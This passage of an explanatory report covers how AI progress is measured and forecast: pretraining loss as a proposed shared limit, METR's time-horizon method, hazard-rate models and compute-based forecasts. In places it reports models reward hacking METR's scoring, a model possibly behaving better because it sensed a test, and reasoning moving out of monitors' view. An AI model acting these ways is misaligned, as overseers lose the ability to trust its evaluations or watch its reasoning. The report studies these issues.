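The exponent is also uncertain. With an irreducible loss of 0.5 and α = 0.1, the fall from 0.90 to 0.80 would mean 18-fold more effective compute instead of 6.5-fold. The irreducible loss and α can both change when a developer changes the training data, so a curve that spans four years of OpenAI models may not follow a single scaling law. OpenAI could reduce the uncertainty by training a series of small models with one recipe and publishing their compute and loss on the same test. Even then, the irreducible loss would be hard to estimate precisely from small models,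 as it has been in controlled experiments.

### Loss as a shared limit

Pachocki wants companies to agree on levels of loss that none of them will cross until they can monitor AI behavior well enough. Loss suits this purpose because it sums up broad ability in one number and doesn't saturate as quickly as a benchmark. A falling loss can also give warning of abilities that nobody has yet thought to test. Developers can measure loss before reinforcement learning, the stage that might produce dangerous behavior. Unlike a limit on training compute, a limit on loss also accounts for better algorithms.

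Kaplan's first objection is that a loss limit would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. A second objection is that developers could easily make their losses look worse without weakening the finished model, for example by changing how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining or by training with a different objective. This would do a developer almost no commercial harm, because customers don't choose models by their pretraining loss. To lower its index score, a company would have to make its product worse or lie about the results. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z, which has an infinite loss but could be as capable as any other.

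Kaplan's third objection is that limiting pretraining could make models less safe. If companies could not improve pretraining, they might apply much heavier reinforcement learning to smaller models, and a flaw in the rewards could then teach bad behavior more strongly. Kaplan cites automated audits of four Claude models that went through post-training together. The score for misaligned behavior (lower is better) was 3.19 for the smallest model, Haiku 5.5, and 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls this preliminary, since Fable 5.2 was also the most aware that it might be in a test and may have behaved better for that reason.

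OpenAI worries about the opposite risk, that a model with stronger pretraining may do more of its reasoning without writing it down, which makes it harder to monitor. Kaplan accepts there is evidence for this, including some loss of readability in GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought, but expects the monitoring models to improve too.

The two positions overlap. Kaplan says Pachocki would base the limits on loss and other measurements, and Kaplan himself would keep loss as an early warning. Kaplan wants to add a capability index measured after all training, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. Evaluators working inside the companies would check the results, whereas The Rupture Brief notes that OpenAI's essays propose no outside checks.

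Ivanov's regression gives a rough estimate of how much a limit on loss alone could slow progress. If the open-weight result also held for frontier companies, freezing the loss would at most halve the pace of progress. The slowdown would probably be smaller, because companies would move researchers and chips from pretraining to reinforcement learning.

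## Trials against human completion times: how the time horizon is measured

METR's time horizon compares AI models with people, whereas pretraining loss and capability indices compare models only with one another. METR therefore has to time people as well as test models. The human times are harder to get, especially for the long tasks that matter most for measuring the newest models.

### Tasks, people and runs

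The task suite METR introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks, which take humans from about a second to more than 20 hours. METR took 157 of them from HCAST, a collection of mostly software tasks, and 5 from RE-Bench, which tests machine-learning research. The other 66 are very short.

METR doesn't count a collection of short tasks as one long task, so a thousand one-hour math problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times. A typical long task is more like debugging a complicated program, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

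METR measures human completion times using contractors with about five years of relevant experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the models, and METR asks them to work as fast as they can. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) puts the typical number of attempts at about four per task.

METR discards failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful completion times. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours, while the ordinary average would be 2.5. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable human times and relied on an expert's estimate.

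To test a model, METR connects it to a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and returns the results. After adjusting the scaffold on a small set of practice tasks, METR runs the model six to eight times on each real task, with a limit on time and tokens. Reviewers then check for reward hacking, where a model passes the automatic scoring without doing the task.

The repeated runs on each task add less information than independent runs would, so adding runs is a poor substitute for adding tasks. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if the runs were independent, a model would get the same result on every run for about 60% of tasks, but the actual figure is 83%.

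### From success rates to a horizon

METR assumes that a model's chance of success p depends on the human time t in this way:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% horizon, since p is one half when t equals h. The slope β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The fitted h and β for each model are the values that make its observed successes and failures most likely. Tasks from the same family, such as several versions of one puzzle, get less weight, so 16 related tasks count as much as 4 unrelated ones.

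Solving for t gives the horizon at any success rate:

p-horizon = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For an 80% success rate, the expression in the first bracket is 1/0.8 − 1, or 1/4. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quotes METR's original results for GPT-5: 2 hours 17 minutes (137 minutes) at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. These two figures determine the slope:

25 = 137 × (1/4)^(1/β), so 4^(1/β) ≈ 5.5 and β ≈ 0.815

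The table keeps the 50% horizon at 137 minutes and changes only the slope. The middle row is GPT-5.

| β | 80% horizon | Chance on a 1-hour task | Chance on an 8-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9 minutes | 60% | 35% |
| 0.815 | 25 minutes | 66% | 26% |
| 1.5 | 54 minutes | 78% | 13% |

Two models with the same 50% horizon can therefore differ a lot in reliability. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes but an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes. This tenfold gap implies a β of about 0.6. The gap for GPT-5 was about 5.5-fold.

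The formula also gives GPT-5 a 99% horizon of about 29 seconds, but that figure can't be trusted. In a January 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa estimates that measuring 99% reliability would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths. Nearly all of them would have to be free of errors, because if 2% were broken, even a perfect model would score 98% and its 99% horizon would come out as zero.

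The 80% horizon is also read off the fitted curve rather than measured separately. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so getting better at very long tasks can flatten a model's curve and lower its 80% horizon.

### Revisions of the method

In the original study of March 2025, Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had reached nearly an hour. They included very short tasks so they could plot old models such as GPT-2, whose horizon is measured in seconds, on the same graph.

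By January 2026 the newest models could do most of the original tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, which brought the total from 170 to 228. Many of the removals and revisions dealt with confusing instructions, faulty scoring or tasks that were easy to reward-hack. The number of tasks of at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only 5 of those 31. The new suite moved individual horizons considerably:

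| Model | Original horizon (minutes) | Revised horizon (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. The program had penalized large values of β (regularization), which made every curve slightly too flat. A strong model succeeds at most of the tasks in the suite, so flattening its curve moves the point where it crosses 50% to longer tasks. Removing the penalty cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

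The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues introduced harder tasks with checkable answers. Public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours, and the horizon doubled about every 3.6 months, which is about tenfold growth in a year.

METR also tested models on tasks that call for judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review, models were asked to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The 27-hour figure does not cover such work, although Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on hard-to-score tasks too.

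### Joining old and new results

A trend from 2019 to the present has to combine results from different task sets. In January METR re-estimated 14 of its 33 models on the revised suite. It kept the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which would have needed major changes to the scaffold. The long-run doubling time barely moved, but the more recent trend did:

| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks |
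|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days, with old estimates for the earliest models |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR thinks the added tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. On the revised tasks, older models looked weaker and newer ones stronger, which made progress since 2023 look faster. The set of models also changed somewhat, so the change in tasks may not explain the whole difference.

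The doubling time estimated in November, 3.6 months (about 110 days), is longer than the January estimate for models since 2024 and shorter than the January estimate for models since 2023. The November and January estimates use different tasks and periods, so neither comparison shows that the pace of progress changed.

Drawing a trend through single results from different task suites can be badly misleading. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026. If a model released in November had a horizon of 27 hours, the horizon would have doubled 1.2 times in nine months, or once every 7.7 months, which is less than half the pace METR reports.

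However, the 12-hour figure was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). If the true value was 5.3 hours, the rise to 27 hours took 2.3 doublings, or one every 3.8 months, which is close to METR's trend. The new tasks may also be harder for a model than old tasks that take humans the same time. To link two suites properly, METR has to run a good number of the same models on both, as it did in January.

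### How uncertain is one model's horizon?

Kwa wrote that he had no idea whether the true horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. METR's estimate at the time was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise because models tend to fail on the same tasks, but Kwa still sees little point in asking if a model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best.

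METR's own sensitivity analysis and a reanalysis by ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, show how much the choices behind a horizon matter:

| Change to the analysis | Effect on 50% horizons |
|---|---|
| Use only private tasks | −40% for Opus 4.6; usually within 5–10% for others |
| Use a different reasonable curve | Up to −35% for recent models |
| Correct for noise in human times | About −25% to −40% for Opus 4.6, very uncertain |
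| Cap all task lengths at 8 hours | −10% to −15% for recent models |
| Take failed human attempts into account | +28% to +47% |

METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of error, often a factor of two in either direction. The drop for Opus 4.6 came almost entirely from a few public RE-Bench tasks on which it did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on them, and METR suspects the model is simply good at optimization problems. Cotra counted only 19 software tasks longer than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once, so only five were left to show where its limit lay.

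Adding enough long tasks is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars.

A logistic curve with a realistic slope gives failure on a very easy task a probability close to zero, but models do occasionally fail such tasks. Fitting those failures flattens the whole curve, and because the suite has so few long tasks to constrain it, the 50% point shifts to a longer task length.

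METR demonstrated this by recalculating Opus 4.6's horizons as if it had succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. The hypothetical model was strictly better than the real one, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled. When METR gave all models the same slope, β, the curves predicted results on unseen task families better, which suggests that many of the differences in β between models are noise.

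Human times are noisy too. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. The tasks with the longest recorded times therefore likely include many whose times are too high, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. METR can't rule out that the right correction is zero, or that it is as large as 60%.

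Leaving out failed attempts has the opposite effect. Suppose one person finishes a task in two hours and another gives up after six. METR records two hours, although the second attempt suggests that the task often takes longer. METR left out failures because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. Still, the omission means that not every correction to METR's figures would lower them.

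The scaffold made less difference in METR's tests. When METR moved from its own software, Vivaria, to the widely used Inspect, it ran five models on the original tasks with both. Only GPT-4o and o3 showed a significant difference, and both did better with Vivaria. On the revised tasks, o3 had a horizon of 116 minutes with Vivaria and 119 with Inspect.

Limiting how a model may reason affects its horizon far more. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that the model's 50% horizon is probably 15 to 40 minutes when it has to answer without writing out any reasoning. The estimate uses a different task suite from METR's, so subtracting it from METR's figures wouldn't give the size of the effect, but a horizon clearly depends on the setup as well as the model.

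### Does every doubling mean the same?

On METR's graph, a rise in time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes looks as large as a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nguyen and Fithian tested whether the two are equally hard to achieve. They estimated each task's difficulty from the results of 26 AI models, then fitted a flexible curve relating difficulty to human time. METR had assumed a straight line on a logarithmic scale.

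Task difficulty hardly increased between human completion times of 2 and 30 minutes, but outside that range it rose roughly as METR had assumed. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nguyen and Fithian's curves also predicted held-out results better than the METR-style baseline on all twelve measures, mostly because they improved the estimates for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

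Part of the frontier's rise from about 4 minutes to an hour, between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, therefore took relatively little improvement in ability. Yet when Nguyen and Fithian plotted their models' underlying ability scores without converting them into minutes, the scores almost exactly matched METR's published horizons after rescaling. METR's graph may thus be a good record of ability even where its labels in minutes are wrong. This may not hold for longer tasks, whose difficulty could also rise unusually slowly or quickly over some range.

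### Why doubling times are more robust

ErnestScribbler carried the uncertainty in human times through the whole calculation. The confidence intervals for horizons widened by 14%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

If every recorded human time were double the true time, every horizon would be doubled too. On a logarithmic graph, the whole trend would shift upwards but keep the same slope, so the doubling time would not change. It would change only if the recorded times were off by a different factor for short tasks than for long ones.

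Even then, a fairly large error in task length can have little effect on the doubling time if the trend is long. Suppose the one-minute tasks have the right length but the 16-hour tasks really take 8 hours. A rise from 1 minute to 16 hours looks like 9.9 doublings when it is really 8.9, so the true doubling time is about 11% longer than measured. For a rise from 1 hour to 16 hours, assuming the one-hour tasks are also correct, the same error makes three doublings look like four, so the true doubling time is a third longer than measured.

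Claims about the last year or two are therefore less secure than the long-run trend. According to Kwa, a colleague, Tom Cunningham, pointed out that most of the longer tasks have no measured human times, so a consistent error in their estimated lengths could have distorted the apparent acceleration in 2025.

ErnestScribbler raises the possibility that METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people. If so, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short, and horizons would have grown faster than the graph shows. The public data aren't enough to tell whether this happened.

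### Other domains and longer projects

Kwa warns that horizons differ between domains by orders of magnitude. METR found roughly similar horizons for mathematics and software, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer through its visual interface, partly because models perceived the screen poorly. A model with a two-hour software horizon would have a horizon of only one to three minutes on such work. Kwa puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes, compared with about two hours on the original software tasks.

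In some domains the method fails because tasks that take people longer are not reliably harder for AI. METR found only a weak relationship between human time and AI success on questions about videos. OpenAI found no correlation between the price of freelance software jobs and its models' success on them, although price should roughly reflect the hours involved. Where human time barely predicts success, β is close to zero and the 50% point means little.

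A long horizon does not mean that people can hand over every shorter task. Some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, particularly when mistakes are serious and hard to spot. Doubling the horizon also doesn't double the share of work that AI can do. If a model needs help half as often, the remaining failures may be more complicated and take a person longer to fix.

Horizons of months or years are also hard to define. A person on a three-year project gets feedback from managers and works with colleagues, but METR's tasks include no feedback or collaboration. Kwa therefore thinks there is no right answer to whether a three-year horizon would mean that an AI can do the project alone or with the usual supervision.

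Cotra doubts that many tasks are inherently that long. A team can divide a month-long software project into parts, even though several people can't usefully share the debugging of one failing test. If AI agents could consistently do 80-hour tasks and divide larger projects well, they might keep making progress on projects of any size. Cotra expects this probably won't fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself be a two-month task. One of Cotra's colleagues at METR has proposed measuring such projects by how long a large team would need, instead of one person.

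## From effective compute to time horizon: theory and regressions

To predict how a compute slowdown would affect time horizons, forecasters need to know how the horizon depends on effective compute. The usual candidate is a power law, in which each tenfold increase in effective compute multiplies the horizon by the same factor. Simple theories of how agents fail suggest this form but give different values for the factor.

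### From errors per step to a power law

For a model with the same chance ε of ruining a task at every step, the 50% horizon is about 0.69/ε steps. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, give the horizon H for any success rate s:

H = ln(s) / ln(1 − ε) ≈ −ln(s) / ε

Whatever the success rate, halving the error rate doubles the horizon. Fogelson and colleagues add that error typically falls as a power of compute. If that also holds for the steps of a task, then:

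ε ∝ (A × C)^(−γ), and therefore H ∝ (A × C)^γ

As before, A is algorithmic efficiency and C is training compute. The exponent γ sets how much extra effective compute lengthens the horizon.

Sinha and colleagues tested execution on its own by giving models a dictionary that paired words with numbers, and a list of words to look up, and asking for the sum. With at least 80% accuracy, GPT-5 could handle 2,176 words in one go, Claude Sonnet 4 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. According to the formula, these models made an error about once in 10,000, 2,000 and 540 steps respectively, so all three would have scored above 99.8% on a test of single steps.

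Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same idea to METR's data, using minutes of human work in place of steps. He proposed a constant hazard rate, meaning that an agent that has succeeded so far always has the same chance of failing in the next minute's worth of work. Each agent then has a half-life, which equals its 50% horizon. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has only a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's, so it can't keep its 50% success rate on a two-day task by treating it as two one-day tasks in a row.

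If the hazard rate is constant, the 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon. METR's original figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 15 minutes at 80% and 59 minutes at 50%, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise.

### When the assumptions fail

The derivation assumes that errors are independent, that their rate stays constant, and that one error ruins the task. Agents that check their work violate the last assumption. For them, ε has to mean the chance of an error that they never fix. That chance could fall because they make fewer errors or because they catch more of them.

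Errors can also cause more errors. In another version of their experiment, Sinha and colleagues gave models one word per turn and made them answer without reasoning first. Qwen3-32B was nearly perfect on the first turn, but its chance of having made no mistake fell below 50% within 15 turns. At a steady 99% accuracy per turn, that chance would still have been 86% after 15 turns. When they planted wrong answers in the conversation history, models made more mistakes on later turns, and larger models were no less susceptible. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were not affected in this way.

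Reasoning models can still make more errors on the same steps when the task is longer. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B, with reasoning turned on, on chains of arithmetic in which each answer fed into the next. The model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when the task continued to step 48. Most of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, did 31.5 percentage points worse on the first 48 steps when the task had 96.

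METR's data seemed to show the opposite, a hazard that falls as the task goes on. In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, abandoned the constant-hazard hypothesis because of a new analysis that used this formula:

chance of success = e^(−(t/s)^k)

Here t is the task's length, s sets the scale and k is the shape. The hazard is constant when k is 1 and falls when k is below 1. The estimates of k were about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans. The table compares agents with the same 50% horizon.

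| Shape k | Task a tenth of the horizon | Task twice the horizon | Task ten times the horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (constant hazard) | 93% | 25% | 0.1% |
| 0.6 (AI agents) | 84% | 35% | 6% |
| 0.37 (humans) | 74% | 41% | 20% |

Zhao shows that such curves can't establish a falling hazard, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same pattern. Suppose half the tasks are easy and half are hard, and in each hour of work an agent fails 10% of the easy tasks and 80% of the hard ones it has not already failed. After one hour it has not failed 90% of the easy tasks and 20% of the hard ones, or 55% overall. After two hours, this falls to 81% and 4%, or 42.5% overall. The failure rate appears to drop from 45% in the first hour to 23% in the second, although it stayed constant for every task. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to the original essay.

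Repeated runs help separate the two explanations, because an agent's runs on the same task will mostly have the same outcome if tasks differ a lot in difficulty. Zhao used this to correct for the mixture and found no evidence of a falling hazard in METR's data. For nine of the ten strongest models on METR's January 2026 suite, the corrected k was significantly above 1. But when Zhao kept only tasks with measured human times, it was not significantly above 1 for any of them, so the case for a rising hazard is weak.

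The value of k matters because it changes the exponent in the mapping. If the chance of success on n steps is e^(−ε × n^k), then:

H = (0.69/ε)^(1/k), and therefore H ∝ (A × C)^(γ/k)

The power law still holds, but halving the error rate lengthens the horizon 3.2-fold if k is 0.6, 2-fold if k is 1 and 1.4-fold if k is 2. A forecaster who mistakes a mixture of tasks for a falling hazard (k below 1) will therefore overestimate how much each improvement in reliability lengthens the horizon.

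### The hardest part of a task

Longer tasks may be harder because they are more likely to contain one very difficult part. A forum post, *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, models this as a contest in which the agent draws M random numbers and the task draws T, with T proportional to the task's length. The agent succeeds if it has the highest number:

chance of success = M / (M + T)

This is METR's logistic curve with a slope β of 1. In METR's original fits, β ranged from 0.71 to 1.13 for AI models, so the contest model describes the data fairly well with one fewer parameter to fit. That model leaves out failures on the easier parts of a task, while the constant-hazard model leaves out recovery from mistakes. Ord suggested in reply that a more natural model would give the agent a series of subtasks of varying difficulty.

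The contest also gives a power law, but possibly a much steeper one. In the board game Hex, a program with twice its opponent's compute wins about two-thirds of the time, as if M were proportional to compute. If that carried over to METR's tasks, ten times the compute would make the horizon ten times as long. The step-error argument, with a constant hazard and the Chinchilla exponent of 0.154, would make it only 1.4 times as long. Theory therefore gives a reason to try a power law, but the range is too wide for it to be a good guide to the exponent.

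### The same progress on two scales

The error rate ε cannot fall below zero, but the time horizon has no upper limit. A small developer can therefore seem to be catching up with a large one in error rate while falling behind in time horizon.

Fogelson and colleagues illustrate this with two developers who have equally good models when GPT-4 comes out in March 2023. Both benefit from cheaper computation, at 1.36-fold a year, and from better algorithms, at 2.8-fold. The leader also increases its investment threefold each year. On a logarithmic scale, the follower's effective compute then grows 55% as fast as the leader's. This table uses their constants, including METR's old seven-month doubling time:

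| Years after GPT-4 | Leader's 50% horizon | Follower's 50% horizon | Leader's success on a 1-hour task | Follower's success on a 1-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 hours | 22 minutes | 51% | 29% |
| 5 | 37 hours | 2.6 hours | 96% | 69% |
| 10 | 14,000 hours | 67 hours | over 99.9% | 97% |

After ten years, someone who only needs one-hour tasks done would barely notice the difference, but the leader would be more than 200 times ahead for someone who needs the longest possible project done. The gap on the one-hour task first widens from 22 points to 26, then shrinks to less than 3.

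Fogelson and colleagues call a measure "meek" if such a gap eventually closes and "mighty" if it never does. They prove that every measure with an upper limit is meek. A measure that has no upper limit and grows smoothly enough is meek only if it rises more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. This double logarithm (in base 10) rises only from 1.4 to 1.7 as compute goes from 10²⁵ to 10⁵⁰ FLOP. If the horizon follows a power law, even its logarithm rises much faster than the double logarithm, so the gap keeps widening on METR's logarithmic graph too.

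The example assumes that new algorithms reach everyone at once. If the leader keeps its best methods secret, the follower will take longer to catch up on one-hour tasks, but it will still catch up as long as some improvements spread.

### Why a compute slowdown would count twice

Whitfill and colleagues let F in their formula for the horizon, Y = F(A × C), be any smooth function, and add an equation for where A comes from. Writing X for the compute spent on experiments, it is:

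yearly change in A ∝ A^(1−b) × X^λ

Here λ is the benefit of running more experiments, and b measures how much harder it becomes to find improvements as methods get better. Dividing both sides by A gives a growth rate proportional to X^λ / A^b. If experimental compute grows exponentially, A settles into steady growth in which X^λ and A^b rise at the same rate. On a logarithmic scale:

growth of A = (λ/b) × growth of X

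The horizon grows γ times as fast as effective compute, where γ is again the exponent. If training and experiments keep constant shares of a company's research compute, the two equations combine into:

growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/b) × growth of research compute

Halving the growth rate of compute therefore halves the growth rate of the horizon. The effect is this large because slower compute growth leaves the company with less compute both for training and for the experiments that improve its algorithms. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year regardless, cutting compute growth from fourfold to twofold a year would slow the horizon's growth by only 28%.

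Whitfill and colleagues infer that F is a power law because horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. Under their equations, both could grow steadily only if γ stayed constant. The data from those years don't show whether γ would stay constant at larger scales.

The equation for A includes no researchers, human or artificial. Omitting human researchers makes little difference, since halving compute growth slowed the horizon's growth by about 45% when Whitfill and colleagues added human staff. Omitting AI researchers is more serious because it rules out by assumption a feedback loop in which AI improves its own algorithms without more chips. METR has since attributed most of the recent doubling in Anthropic's pace of progress to AI's help with research.

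### The test on Llama and Qwen

Whitfill and colleagues measured γ by comparing models within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. They fitted one shared slope to 30 data points covering about four orders of magnitude of compute, with a separate intercept for each combination of family and benchmark. Compute explained 90.6% of the variation that remained after they accounted for those intercepts (R² = 0.906).

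The flattening at the top may have occurred because all the Llama models had the same training text, so the larger ones added parameters without adding data. Whitfill and colleagues therefore used the Chinchilla formula to replace each model's compute with the amount that would have reached the same loss with the best split between parameters and data. This raised the R² to 0.949 and gave a slope of about 0.454, which means that ten times the compute would make the horizon 2.8 times as long.

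The high R² makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The 30 points come from far fewer than 30 models, because one model can contribute a point for each of several benchmarks. The Qwen horizons are derived from benchmark scores, so a bend in the relation between scores and horizons could distort the slope. Whitfill and colleagues measured the Llama horizons on METR's tasks, but less carefully than METR usually does.

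The slope is also about three times the Chinchilla exponent. The simple step-error argument can still hold if errors on METR's tasks fall faster with compute than errors in predicting ordinary text, but nobody has measured those errors directly.

### The forecast to 2033

OpenAI projects that growth in its compute spending will slow markedly from about 2028. Because of this slowdown, Whitfill and colleagues forecast that AI will be able to do one-month tasks at 50% reliability in 2033 rather than 2029. At 80% reliability, their forecast is seven years later than a simple trend would suggest.

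More demanding milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress they require has to happen after the slowdown. If γ also declines as compute grows, as the flattening in the Llama and Qwen data weakly suggests, the delays get longer, and the delay for one-week tasks at 50% reliability goes from two years to seven.

The trend the forecast starts from is now out of date. If the 27-hour horizon that METR reported in November 2026 keeps doubling every 3.6 months, public models will reach a working month, about 167 hours, in the second half of 2027, before OpenAI's projected slowdown begins. The slowdown would then delay longer or more reliable work, and a milestone that the forecast puts in 2033 could arrive without that delay.

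### What a regression across releases measures

A simpler approach is to plot the horizons of released models against their training compute. The forum post *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)* did this with METR's horizons and Epoch AI's compute estimates, and found a slope of 0.694 with an R² of 0.73. Since 10^0.694 is about 5, ten times the compute was associated with a horizon about five times as long.

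The title includes "kind of" because newer models also had better algorithms. Qwen2 72B took about as much compute to train as GPT-3.5 but could do much longer tasks. Time horizon was more closely correlated with release date than with compute. For GPT models alone, the slope was 0.509, so ten times the compute went with tasks 3.2 times longer, but only four models had the necessary data.

The size of the confounding follows from Y ∝ (A × C)^γ. Suppose compute grows fourfold and algorithmic efficiency threefold each year. In orders of magnitude, that is 0.60 a year from compute and 0.48 from algorithms. A regression on compute alone credits compute with the progress from both:

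measured slope = γ × (0.60 + 0.48) / 0.60

If the measured slope is 0.70, γ is 0.70 × 0.60 / 1.08, or about 0.39. With algorithms held fixed, ten times the compute then gives tasks only 2.5 times as long. The answer depends heavily on the assumed rate of algorithmic progress:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Slope at fixed algorithms | Effect of ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 5.0× |
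| 2-fold | 0.47 | 2.9× |
| 3-fold | 0.39 | 2.5× |
| 10-fold | 0.26 | 1.8× |

The 3-fold row is close to the 2.8-fold effect that Whitfill and colleagues found within model families, which is mildly reassuring. But the correction assumes every release lies on the average trend for both compute and algorithms. Real releases scatter around that trend, as Qwen2 72B does, so algorithms follow compute less closely and the true γ could be higher. Errors in the compute estimates also tend to flatten the measured slope. However, the same correction applied to the GPT-only slope gives a γ of 0.28, so ten times the compute would lengthen the time horizon only 1.9-fold.

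Applying the release slope to effective compute counts algorithmic progress twice. In this example, effective compute grows 12-fold a year and the horizon grows 2.6-fold. A forecaster can get the horizon growth from either 4^0.70 or 12^0.39, but combining the larger compute growth with the steeper slope gives 12^0.70, or 5.7-fold.

The release slope can also mislead when the balance between compute and algorithms changes. The forum post estimates that 10³¹ FLOP, roughly what half a million of Nvidia's GB300 chips could do in a year, would give a horizon of about 2.5 months. If that is counted as 1,800 hours, a 27-hour horizon would need more than 10²⁸ FLOP on the same line. Anthropic says most of its 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Algorithms, reinforcement learning or both must have contributed far more than they did when the line was fitted.

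### What current compute growth implies

The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Juniewicz and You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026). It grew about sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and could reflect a lull before Nvidia's next chips arrive in volume.

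Chip sales measure additions to the stock of compute, not the total available. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* estimated that total capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, while Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gives 2.6-fold for the latest year. *Data Insights* also reports that compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Individual companies' compute can grow faster than the total supply for a while if they take a larger share of it.

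OpenAI's research compute and time horizons have grown at nearly the same rate, so the table converts each growth figure into a predicted horizon doubling time by treating the two rates as equal. For company spending, the conversion also uses the hardware trend from Fogelson and colleagues, in which computation per dollar improves 1.36-fold a year.

| Measure of compute | Growth per year | Predicted doubling time of the horizon |
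|---|---|---|
| Chips sold each quarter | 2.5× | 9.1 months |
| Total capacity, latest year | 2.6× | 8.7 months |
| Total capacity, since 2022 | 3.3× | 7.0 months |
| OpenAI's spending, with cheaper compute | 4.1× | 5.9 months |
| Anthropic's spending, with cheaper compute | 5.4× | 4.9 months |

None of these predictions is as fast as the 3.6 months that METR measured in November. The company rows are also probably too generous, since the spending includes the cost of serving customers, while the model uses only research compute.

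If γ is 0.454, effective compute would have to grow about 160-fold a year to produce the tenfold yearly growth in horizons that METR measured. If training compute grew fourfold a year, algorithmic efficiency would have to grow about 40-fold, near the top of Epoch AI's 2-fold to 50-fold range. Alternatively, γ may be higher for today's models than for Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, which came out before large-scale reinforcement learning. Comparing models of different sizes within a 2026 family, all trained with the same reinforcement learning, could distinguish between the two explanations.

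## Forecasting models that tie effective compute to automation

Forecasting automation requires more than a forecast of the time horizon. A forecaster has to choose the level of effective compute at which AI could do some body of work, then project when developers will reach that level. Measured trends inform the projection, but the required level is mostly a guess, and the main models set it in different ways.

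### Requirements based on brains and text

The oldest method compares computers with the brain. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec used an estimate of the brain's operations per second to predict human-level AI by 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040, as *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) recounts.

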